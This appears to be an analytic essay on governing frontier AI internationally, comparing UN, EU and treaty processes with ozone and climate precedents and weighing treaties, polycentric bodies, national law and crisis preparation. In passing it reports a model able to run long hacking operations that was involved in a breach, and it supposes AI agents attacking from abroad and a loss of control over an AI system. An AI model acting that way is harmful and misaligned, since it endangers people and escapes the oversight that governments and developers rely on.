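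The testing agreements have produced useful knowledge. When OpenAI disclosed the breach, it cited an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the breach, were increasingly able to carry out long, complex hacking operations. But an institute that works by agreement can warn a company about a model and still have no power to tell it how to contain that model. No institute's findings are publicly known to have blocked a release, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests.

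The common language has had a similarly limited effect. Companies now write about thresholds, safeguards and severe risks in similar terms, which makes their frameworks easier to compare. But they have not agreed on what level of risk counts as severe, so two companies can use the same word for very different dangers.

The defenders' best evidence may be that company frameworks became, according to GovAI, a foundation for California's frontier AI law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a voluntary promise can become legally enforceable. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the California law by releasing a new model, which the company disputes.

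A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, unless the law sets a minimum they cannot change.

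## Whether institutions move as fast as the risks

A legal minimum protects people only if it takes effect before the harm occurs. From the time they formally took up each problem, governments needed 12 years to bring binding limits into force for the ozone layer and 17 for the climate. The UN has been working on AI since 2023 and has no binding rule yet.

### From recognition to obligation

| Step | Ozone | Climate | AI at the UN |
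|---|---|---|---|
| Formal recognition | 1977 | 1988 | 2023 |
| First general agreement | 1985 | 1992 | 2024, not binding |
| Numerical limits adopted | 1987 | 1997 | None |
| Limits in force | 1989 | 2005 | None |
| Years from recognition to limits in force | 12 | 17 | Over 3 so far |

The starting years are debatable. They mark a UN action plan on the ozone layer, a General Assembly resolution on the climate, and the AI advisory body that Guterres convened. Scientists had warned of each risk earlier, and counting from those warnings would make the institutions look even slower.

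Ratification accounts for much of the difference in speed between the ozone and climate responses. The Montreal Protocol came into force less than 16 months after governments adopted it. Kyoto took more than seven years, because industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 had to ratify it first. After the United States refused, the others could not reach that share without Russia, which ratified in November 2004. The Paris Agreement took less than 11 months, partly because governments could choose their own targets. They did not hold their first global stocktake until 2023.

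The delay mattered more for the climate than for the ozone layer, because the ozone limits came early enough for the layer to recover. In the 17 years before Kyoto's limits came into force, the world released roughly 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and much of the resulting warming will last for centuries.

The UN has been quick to create bodies on AI. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces the steps from the advisory body to the Global Digital Compact, a cooperation agreement that all 193 members adopted in 2024, and then to the August 2025 resolution that created the scientific panel and the Dialogue. The panel issued its first report in July 2026, and delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue that month. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International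 Cooperation, any common understandings that governments reach will feed into a review of the compact in September 2027.

None of these steps creates a legal duty. Oweke, the former negotiator, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review and perhaps strengthen the panel and the Dialogue only in 2027 or 2028, though any government may propose a new resolution before then. If governments agreed on the outline of a treaty at the September 2027 review, then moved as fast as they did between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol's entry into force, the treaty's limits would take effect in mid-2031.

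Even the EU, which doesn't need each member state to ratify its laws, took over five years to be able to enforce AI rules on frontier developers. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained that power in August 2026. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

### Less than one pledge cycle left for 1.5°C

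The remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C stood at 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in November 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), which projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year. At that rate, the budget will last

150 ÷ 43.3 ≈ 3.5 years,

or until some time in 2030. The next round of plans under the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle is also due in 2030, and most of those plans will probably set targets for 2040. The cycle therefore has no full turn left in which to keep warming below 1.5°C, although governments may strengthen a plan at any time.

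Another estimate leaves even less time. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts the budget at 130 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. That budget starts from the beginning of 2026, according to the University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*, so at 42 billion tonnes a year it runs out in early 2029. For an 83% chance, the budget was only 30 billion tonnes, which the world had used up by about September 2026.

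These budgets are uncertain by more than a year's emissions. Although the world emitted another 42 billion tonnes in a year, the estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes because scientists found that human-caused warming had risen less than they expected. A similar revision could lengthen or shorten the time governments have by a year.

The calculation also assumes constant emissions. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, the budget of 150 billion tonnes would last twice as long, about seven years. But fossil emissions will probably fall by only 0.4% in 2026, the first drop since the pandemic, and the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré expects a rebound when the oil crisis ends, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). Total carbon dioxide emissions are still rising because of land use.

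A five-year planning cycle is better suited to higher warming limits. At the start of 2026, the Global Carbon Project put the remaining budget at 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C, or about 12 and 25 years of emissions. That leaves time for two rounds of plans for 1.7°C and five for 2°C. Every tonne adds some warming, so faster cuts remain worthwhile after the world passes 1.5°C.

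### How far AI moves between two Dialogues

AI has no equivalent of a carbon budget, so the best available measure of its pace is the trend in what the systems can do. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. If that length doubles every four months, the faster of the two rates that the UN panel cites for software tasks, it grows 5.7-fold in the ten months between the first and second Dialogues. The pace may be slightly higher. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that METR's latest data imply a doubling every 3.6 months, which would mean 6.9-fold growth over the same period. The same report says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

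Longer tasks are not proportionally more dangerous, and METR's suite is mostly work that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. They added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these. The models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

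Data from inside the companies suggest that AI is much less reliable at everyday work than benchmarks imply. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks predict tasks 41 and 33 times as long. A 33-fold increase takes only five doublings, or 20 months at the benchmark pace, but Naam argues that the OpenAI figure is growing much more slowly than the forecasts.

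OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long. This suggests that the length of task agents can complete at a given success rate doubled at least once in seven months, which fits both the four-month doubling trend and a slower one.

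The relevant success rate for AI agents depends on the danger. A company that wants to hand over its research to AI needs agents that succeed reliably, while an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. An agent that succeeds in 35% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

Progress could also speed up. METR inspected Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of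 the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The disagreement matters more for yearly meetings than for treaties. If the relevant ability doubled only once a year, it would grow 1.8-fold between the two Dialogues, and an annual report could probably keep up. But it would grow 13-fold over the 45 months that governments took to bring limits into force after the Vienna Convention. An AI treaty that moved as fast as the most successful environmental agreement would therefore need a way to update its rules even if the sceptics are right about the pace.

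### Two decades of talks on cyber operations

The UN has already tried to agree on rules for cyber technology, which moves fast and which rival powers use against each other. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in the Indian Express, recounts the history. The first group of government experts met in 2004. In 2015 a later group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against attacking critical infrastructure, but its successor deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. The General Assembly then created two parallel tracks, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021. A permanent forum has since replaced them, and the norms are still voluntary after 22 years of talks.

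In December 2015, a few months after Russian and American experts had accepted the norms, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The opinion article argues that unenforced norms still build habits of consultation and a common language. This is true, but those benefits would do little for people who lose power in an attack.

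A quicker procedure would probably not have helped much, because the governments disagreed about substance. On cybercrime, where they agreed more, they negotiated a binding UN convention in less than three years and adopted it in December 2024. That treaty mainly requires governments to act against criminals, whereas the 11 norms are meant to restrain governments themselves. An agreement on criminal uses of AI may likewise come sooner than one limiting the models that the United States and China regard as strategic assets.

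### Treaties that change without fresh ratification

When governments agree on a direction, they can save years by deciding in advance how to update the rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. But members can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered through an adjustment, which binds every member six months after formal notice. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries.

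Governments used both methods in London in June 1990. The adjustment, which required industrial countries to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, took effect after about eight months. The amendment, which added other chemicals to the treaty, took about 25 months. In 1992, governments used another adjustment to move the phase-out date up to 1996. An AI treaty could use adjustments to lower a computing threshold as training becomes more efficient.

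Shipping treaties save time by treating silence as consent. Under the safety convention of 1960, two-thirds of the members had to accept each amendment explicitly, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Under the new convention of 1974, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. The proposed charge on shipping emissions relies on a similar rule, but the rule applies only after governments have adopted the charge.

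Legislators can also delegate technical details. The European Commission may change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations on its own, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. But delegation isn't always quick. The EU left the technical standards for high-risk AI to European standards bodies, which missed their 2025 deadline. Their delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI.

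Emergency powers are the fastest option. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. The World Health Organization's director-general can declare an international emergency within days, after hearing an expert committee, but can only recommend measures to governments. Many governments ignored these recommendations during the Covid-19 pandemic.

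All these procedures depend on a treaty or organisation whose members have already agreed to them. No worldwide treaty on frontier AI exists, so governments would have to go through a slow ratification at least once. Every later change might then take less time.

### What haste can cost

Measures imposed quickly can be hard to undo. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people whose assets governments had to freeze. He had no hearing and did not see the evidence against him. The EU's highest court annulled the European order against him in 2008 because it violated his rights, but the UN did not remove him from its list until 2012.

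Governments negotiated the climate convention in about 15 months and attached a list of industrial countries that had to take the lead in cutting emissions. The list still mostly reflects which countries were industrialized in 1992. South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia are not on it, although they are now richer than several countries that are. Changing a country's status requires its consent, and the difficulty of correcting the list probably did more lasting harm than the speed of the talks.

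Moving quickly also tends to favour governments that already have experts and a draft. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Dialogue. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. A quick agreement among the leading AI powers would probably leave out what many poorer governments want most. The UN argues that the Dialogue is needed because the countries most exposed to AI's effects have had the least say in the rules.

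Long talks do not necessarily protect smaller and poorer countries. When the IPCC's October session in Addis Ababa overran, delegates from small islands had to leave. Poorer countries may also suffer most from a delay if, for example, an AI-assisted cyberattack hits hospitals that cannot afford good defences. The consultations took only six months, so including other governments need not take a decade.

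Leaving countries out does more harm under some rules than others. A temporary limit on the largest training runs would mostly bind companies in the United States and China, and would protect other countries even if they had no part in writing it. A permanent system that decides who may buy advanced chips would affect every country's economy, so those left out would have good reason to resist it. Governments could start with a limit that lapses after a year unless they renew it, and use the year to negotiate with everyone else. But the United States and China might find it easier to keep renewing their own rule than to share control over the next one.

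## What critics want built, and the case against global control

Treaty advocates and opponents of global control both fear unchecked power. The advocates worry that two governments and a few companies will decide how much risk everyone else must bear, while the opponents worry that a world authority would decide it. Others would rather connect and strengthen existing institutions than found a new one. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, think a strong agreement on AI may become possible only after a crisis.

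### Treaties with binding limits

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched an appeal at the UN on 21 September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at first. They called on

- companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks;
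- governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.

By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports. Stubb would also prefer such a body within the UN, but he left its form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN. The organisers chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

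The call has no legal force and does not define its thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). UN members need only "explore" an institution, so a government could sign the call and later oppose every proposed design.

Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye made a similar appeal. A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions, and its members negotiate specific limits later, as members of the climate convention did at Kyoto. Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to call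 for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. He wants testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

The Bridgetown summit in November had a more modest aim. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (UN News, 2026) reports that the framework Guterres proposed would include independent oversight, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and support to help every country apply it. But Gill, his technology envoy, said before the summit that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use the framework to build their own safety bodies, so the independent overseers would still need permission from a government or developer to examine a model. The planned discussions left out military AI, though Guterres repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

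Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, went further than the framework. When an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, she said it had to be a condition of the sale. A small country could put that in a contract without waiting for a treaty. But a kill switch would not stop an agent that attacked Barbados from a server abroad. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. These pools could give those countries a reason to take part.

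Some campaigners want outright bans. More than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of a Nobel prize or the Turing Award, have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. In September 2025 it asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit everywhere, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. With less than four weeks left, governments have adopted no such agreement.

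The Global Call for AI Red Lines wants its proposed prohibitions enforced and cites earlier agreements on biological weapons and human cloning, according to its press release. Neither precedent is encouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. UN members failed to agree on a cloning treaty and instead adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005.

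The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted a much stricter treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and monitor runs down to 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and let inspectors monitor it. Members would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, since it could allow developers to build the systems the treaty is meant to prevent while staying under the limit.

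The limit of 16 chips looks extreme, but arithmetic explains it. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so at full speed 16 of them would reach the ban after

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years. A cluster small enough to escape registration could therefore not finish a forbidden run quickly, unless its owner secretly linked it to others.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Enforcing it could also be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments must be ready to destroy a data centre whose owners refuse monitoring. This follows from their premise that one forbidden training run could kill everyone, since sanctions that take years to work would come too late. But someone who puts the risk at 1% may reasonably be more afraid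 of the war such a strike could start.

### A treaty for coal, oil and gas

Climate campaigners want a treaty on the supply of fossil fuels, which the Paris Agreement does not mention. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative proposes that members stop opening new coal mines and oil and gas fields, wind down existing ones with richer producers going first, and help workers and poorer countries through the change. Its supporters can cite the *Production Gap Report 2025*, by the Stockholm Environment Institute and others, which found that governments planned to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel in 2030 as would be consistent with 1.5°C of warming.

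By the end of COP30, 18 countries had joined the effort to negotiate such a treaty. Most are small island states, but Colombia is a large coal exporter. Colombia and the Netherlands also started the Santa Marta process, named after the Colombian port chosen for an April 2026 conference on moving away from fossil fuels. The process lets governments meet to plan the transition without the consent of Saudi Arabia or Russia. It is looser than the proposed treaty, so fossil fuel producers can take part more easily. Australia, one of the world's largest coal exporters, was among the 24 countries that backed a declaration on the transition at COP30.

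A treaty among a few producers would lose part of its effect through the oil market. If members withdraw a million barrels a day, the price rises, buyers use less and other producers pump more. If buyers and other producers respond equally strongly to the price, other producers replace half of the lost supply, so the world burns only half a million barrels a day less. Members could reduce this leakage by also cutting their own demand. In *Buy Coal!* (2012), Bård Harstad suggested that a coalition could also reduce it by buying foreign deposits that are barely worth mining and leaving them in the ground.

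### Whether treaties can work without the leading powers

Treaty advocates regard most present AI institutions as forums for discussion. They want an institution with the right to inspect laboratories and the power to act on what it finds. The main objection is that the governments with the most AI development to regulate will not join a treaty.

China's position is less clear than America's. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that governments should soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework", according to The Irish Times. China therefore accepts a UN role in principle, but Chatham House judges that Beijing cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, which a treaty with strong verification would probably need.

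Advocates can reply that other countries should start anyway. The 1997 landmine treaty greatly reduced the use and trade of anti-personnel mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But each mine a member does not lay makes people safer whatever outsiders do, whereas a frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the dangerous activity. Members might still persuade outsiders to join by restricting access to their markets, as in a climate club, and Emmanuel Macron has suggested making access conditional on safety principles.

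The landmine treaty has also lost Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which left because they fear a Russian attack. Finland's president helped write the AI call, and the Estonian and Latvian leaders signed it. Even governments that favour international rules can leave a treaty when they feel threatened. An AI treaty would have to survive the same pressure between rivals who both expect a military advantage from AI.

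### Many institutions instead of one

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor argue that a set of loosely connected institutions can have advantages over a single comprehensive treaty. Governments differ in what they want and can deliver, and rules that suit shipping may not suit forests. Separate bodies can allow for these differences and change their rules at different speeds. Keohane and Victor did not think every such arrangement was good, and proposed judging each by standards such as whether its rules fit together, whom it answers to and how well it uses knowledge.

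Their best example came five years later, in 2016, when the members of the ozone treaty agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Scientists estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The ozone treaty already had a fund, trade rules and a membership, so negotiators did not have to create them. Even the US Senate approved the amendment, in 2022.

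Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for research on how communities manage shared resources, thought it a mistake to wait for a global solution to climate change. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she argued that cities, companies and households can start at once because many of the steps that cut emissions also give them cleaner air and lower energy bills. Different places can try different policies and learn from the results, and people cooperate more readily when they trust each other. She acknowledged that local action can shift emissions elsewhere and that some people will benefit from others' efforts without contributing. Her fieldwork covered irrigation systems, fisheries and forests, whose users can often see what their neighbours take, whereas a government cannot watch a foreign laboratory in the same way.

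Thomas Hale's *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020) explains how early movers can make it worthwhile for others to act. Suppose each of ten countries gains 1 from its own cut in emissions, and a cut costs the first country 0.9, the second 1.1 and so on up to 2.7 for the tenth. If one country's cut doesn't affect the others' costs, only the first country acts. But if each cut lowers the others' costs by 0.25 by making clean technology cheaper, the second country pays 0.85 and acts too. The third then pays 0.8, and eventually all ten act. If each cut lowers the others' costs by only 0.05, the second country would still pay 1.05, so only the first acts.

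In AI, this mechanism can work in either direction. When a company publishes a good safety test, it becomes easier for its rivals to be careful. But if the company slows down, it may leave its rivals more customers to win, so they would lose more business by slowing down too. People who want catalytic cooperation in AI should therefore start with tools and information, and not expect one company's pause to spread by itself.

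Several current efforts fit this approach. On 9 November, governments and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders backed the Paris Call. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that the UN Dialogue produce a roadmap with a shared framework for evaluating frontier models, including disclosure thresholds and baseline transparency requirements. The UN's scientific panel and national regulators would develop the framework together.

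Governments can also proceed through the G20 when a major power is absent. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes the declaration they adopted in Johannesburg in 2025 without the United States. The declaration dealt mainly with development, though, so it did little about frontier risks.

Critics of this approach say that adding more institutions does not make weak ones stronger. A company can favour the forum with the easiest rules, and a danger can go unaddressed because each body expects another to deal with it. Defenders answer that one central body could fail more completely. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp concluded in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that locking in a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

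The defence works better for climate than for AI. Every tonne of carbon emissions that one climate body prevents does some good, even if the others fail. In AI, if a developer refuses every institution that asks for access, five institutions may achieve no more than one.

### The case against a world authority

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he did not want to stifle something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Justice Department would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that he also rejected global government and pledged to oppose global taxes.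 His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Trump supported his argument by falsely claiming that the people now warning about AI had earlier said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* explains that he was referring to a 2018 UN report, which said the world was about 12 years from passing 1.5°C of warming and did not predict that everyone would die.

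The case against global control is stronger without the comparison. Voters can't remove an international agency that regulates badly, as they can a national government. If AI leads to new medicines or faster growth, a rule that delays it also means more deaths and lower incomes. And a country that is ahead gives up some of its advantage by sharing control. Trump made this last point after meeting Xi, telling reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

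Treaty advocates usually give too little attention to the concern about concentrated power. An authority able to stop any dangerous training run would have to know where the world's advanced chips are and what their owners do with them. Whoever controlled it could let friends build systems while forbidding rivals to build them. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that competition between states limits tyranny, because people under a dictatorship can see richer and freer countries abroad. A totalitarian world government would have no such rival and might last for a very long time. He considers this a catastrophic risk in its own right.

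An authority could also fall under the influence of the companies it is meant to regulate. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight as Trump rejected it. They may be sincere, but strict rules could still help them by burdening smaller competitors more. A testing regime that costs $50 million a year would take 0.25% of revenue from a company that brings in $20 billion, and half from one that brings in $100 million.

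Supporters of an international body can answer that none of the September proposals would create a world government. IAEA inspectors can report a violation, but they have no army and cannot punish anyone. A treaty could likewise separate inspectors from those who decide on penalties, and it could exempt small developers. But MIRI would find it harder to give this answer, because its treaty would need far more intrusive monitoring and its leaders are willing to consider force.

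Power can also concentrate without a global authority. Guterres argues that it is already moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". If superintelligence could give a company or government decisive power, leaving its development to competition might produce the concentration that Caplan fears.

### National law and resilience

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Boston 25 News that the interesting question is which mechanisms actually provide control. Some critics of the treaty campaign would start with existing law. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, says people are losing control of AI companies, not of the technology. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies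 carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce European technology law and laws against hacking, and thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls but also wants national governments to act immediately. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he argues that every country should license AI systems before development and again before release, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also wants to halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI systems that improve themselves. Aguirre and Trump agree on almost nothing except that national governments should act.

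National law mostly applies only within a country's borders, but if the United States and China both adopted Aguirre's licences, they could cover most frontier developers without an international agreement. Each would still have to trust the other to enforce its law, a problem treaty inspectors are meant to solve.

Another alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think trying to keep advanced AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave the world dependent on too few safeguards. They prefer many layers of defence, such as faster repair of software flaws and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related argument for developing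 technologies that help defenders more than attackers.

Climate adaptation offers some evidence for this view. The World Meteorological Organization found that deaths from weather, climate and water disasters fell by nearly two-thirds between 1970 and 2019, although the number of recorded disasters rose fivefold. Better warnings were one of the main reasons for the fall in deaths. But economic losses rose, and warning systems can't keep an island habitable if the sea submerges it.

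Resilience protects people best from harms they can survive and learn from. It would help a hospital recover from an AI-assisted cyberattack, but hardly anyone claims it would be enough against a hostile superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI will probably spread slowly enough for ordinary methods of control to keep working. Their case therefore depends partly on the speed of progress, one of their main disagreements with MIRI.

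Poor countries would also need help to become resilient. Gill, citing the World Bank, said before Bridgetown that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six. If rich countries rely on resilience without paying for it elsewhere, much of the world will have no say in how companies develop AI and little defence against it.

### Preparing for a crisis

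Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) take the most pessimistic view of present diplomacy. Their Chatham House report, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March, considers binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" today. The United States and China put national advantage first, while other governments want access to the technology more than strict rules. Regulators also cannot match AI companies' money or knowledge. The report contrasts the €1 billion the EU set aside for its AI Act with an estimate of more than $500 billion in investment by the largest cloud companies in 2026.

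No international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI, in the view of Wilkinson and colleagues. They expect that a serious crisis, such as a financial collapse or a loss of control over an AI system, might weaken the resistance. Governments would then reach for whatever plan was available, so experts should prepare a good one in advance. They recommend

- drafting treaty texts in separate parts that governments can adopt quickly, with red lines agreed beforehand;
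- giving AI safety institutes formal powers for a crisis and defining what would trigger them;
- building ways to shut down a model or distribute a repair quickly;
- setting up back-channels between governments and between experts;
- getting companies to share more information about capabilities and failures.

One of their examples is the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it took effect that October. They moved that fast partly because IAEA experts had already drafted guidelines, which supports the advice to prepare texts in advance. But the treaty only required governments to warn each other, and a general convention on nuclear safety didn't follow until 1994. The report also credits the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 with clarifying norms for states, but those norms are still voluntary.

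The break-in at Hugging Face, four months after the report appeared, was a small test of the theory. It helped to prompt the leaders' call in September and gave governments a concrete danger to discuss in Bridgetown, but no government accepted a new binding limit in response. The incident may have been too small to overcome the resistance, in which case governments are waiting for a worse one before they act.

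That is the main problem with relying on a crisis, because the first catastrophe might also be the last. Suppose that serious but survivable crises happen a times as often as unrecoverable ones, and that each survivable crisis has a probability s of producing an agreement that removes the danger. If the odds stay constant, the chance that the unrecoverable event comes before such an agreement is

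1 ÷ (1 + as).

If survivable crises are nine times as common as unrecoverable ones and every survivable crisis leads to an effective agreement, the chance is still 10%. If only one in three does, it is 25%, and if one in ten does, it is 53%. The preparations that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend are valuable because they could raise this share. But they cannot bring the chance below 10% in this example, since the first crisis may be the unrecoverable one. Reducing the risk further would require action before any crisis.

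The report does not claim that crises are desirable, and most of its preparations would be useful immediately. Governments can share incident reports and open back-channels while still pursuing a treaty. The greater danger is that politicians use the prospect of a crisis as an excuse to postpone difficult decisions. The approach is weaker still for climate change, because even if a terrible heatwave persuades governments to act, the carbon dioxide that made it worse will stay in the air for centuries.

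### Tests each position would improve

The table assumes that each camp gets most of what it asks for. "National action" covers both national law and resilience.

| Test | Binding treaties | Building on existing bodies | National action | Preparing for a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | Improves, through incident reports and inspection | Improves, through joint testing | Improves at home; no shared account between rivals | Improves, if companies share data |
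| Cover the relevant actors | Unmet while the leading powers stay out | Improves among willing governments and companies | Unmet for most foreign developers and emitters | Unmet before a crisis |
| Commit them | Improves | Improves, mostly through voluntary promises | Improves at home; no duties between states | Unmet before a crisis, though texts would be ready |
| Check them | Improves, if members accept inspectors | Unmet where a developer or government refuses access | Improves at home | Improves slightly, through new monitoring tools |
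| Compel them | Improves only if the treaty has penalties | Mostly unmet | Improves at home | Unmet before a crisis |
| Act in time | Unmet if talks and ratification take years | Improves for small steps | Improves where governments want to act | Improves after a survivable crisis; unmet if the first is final |
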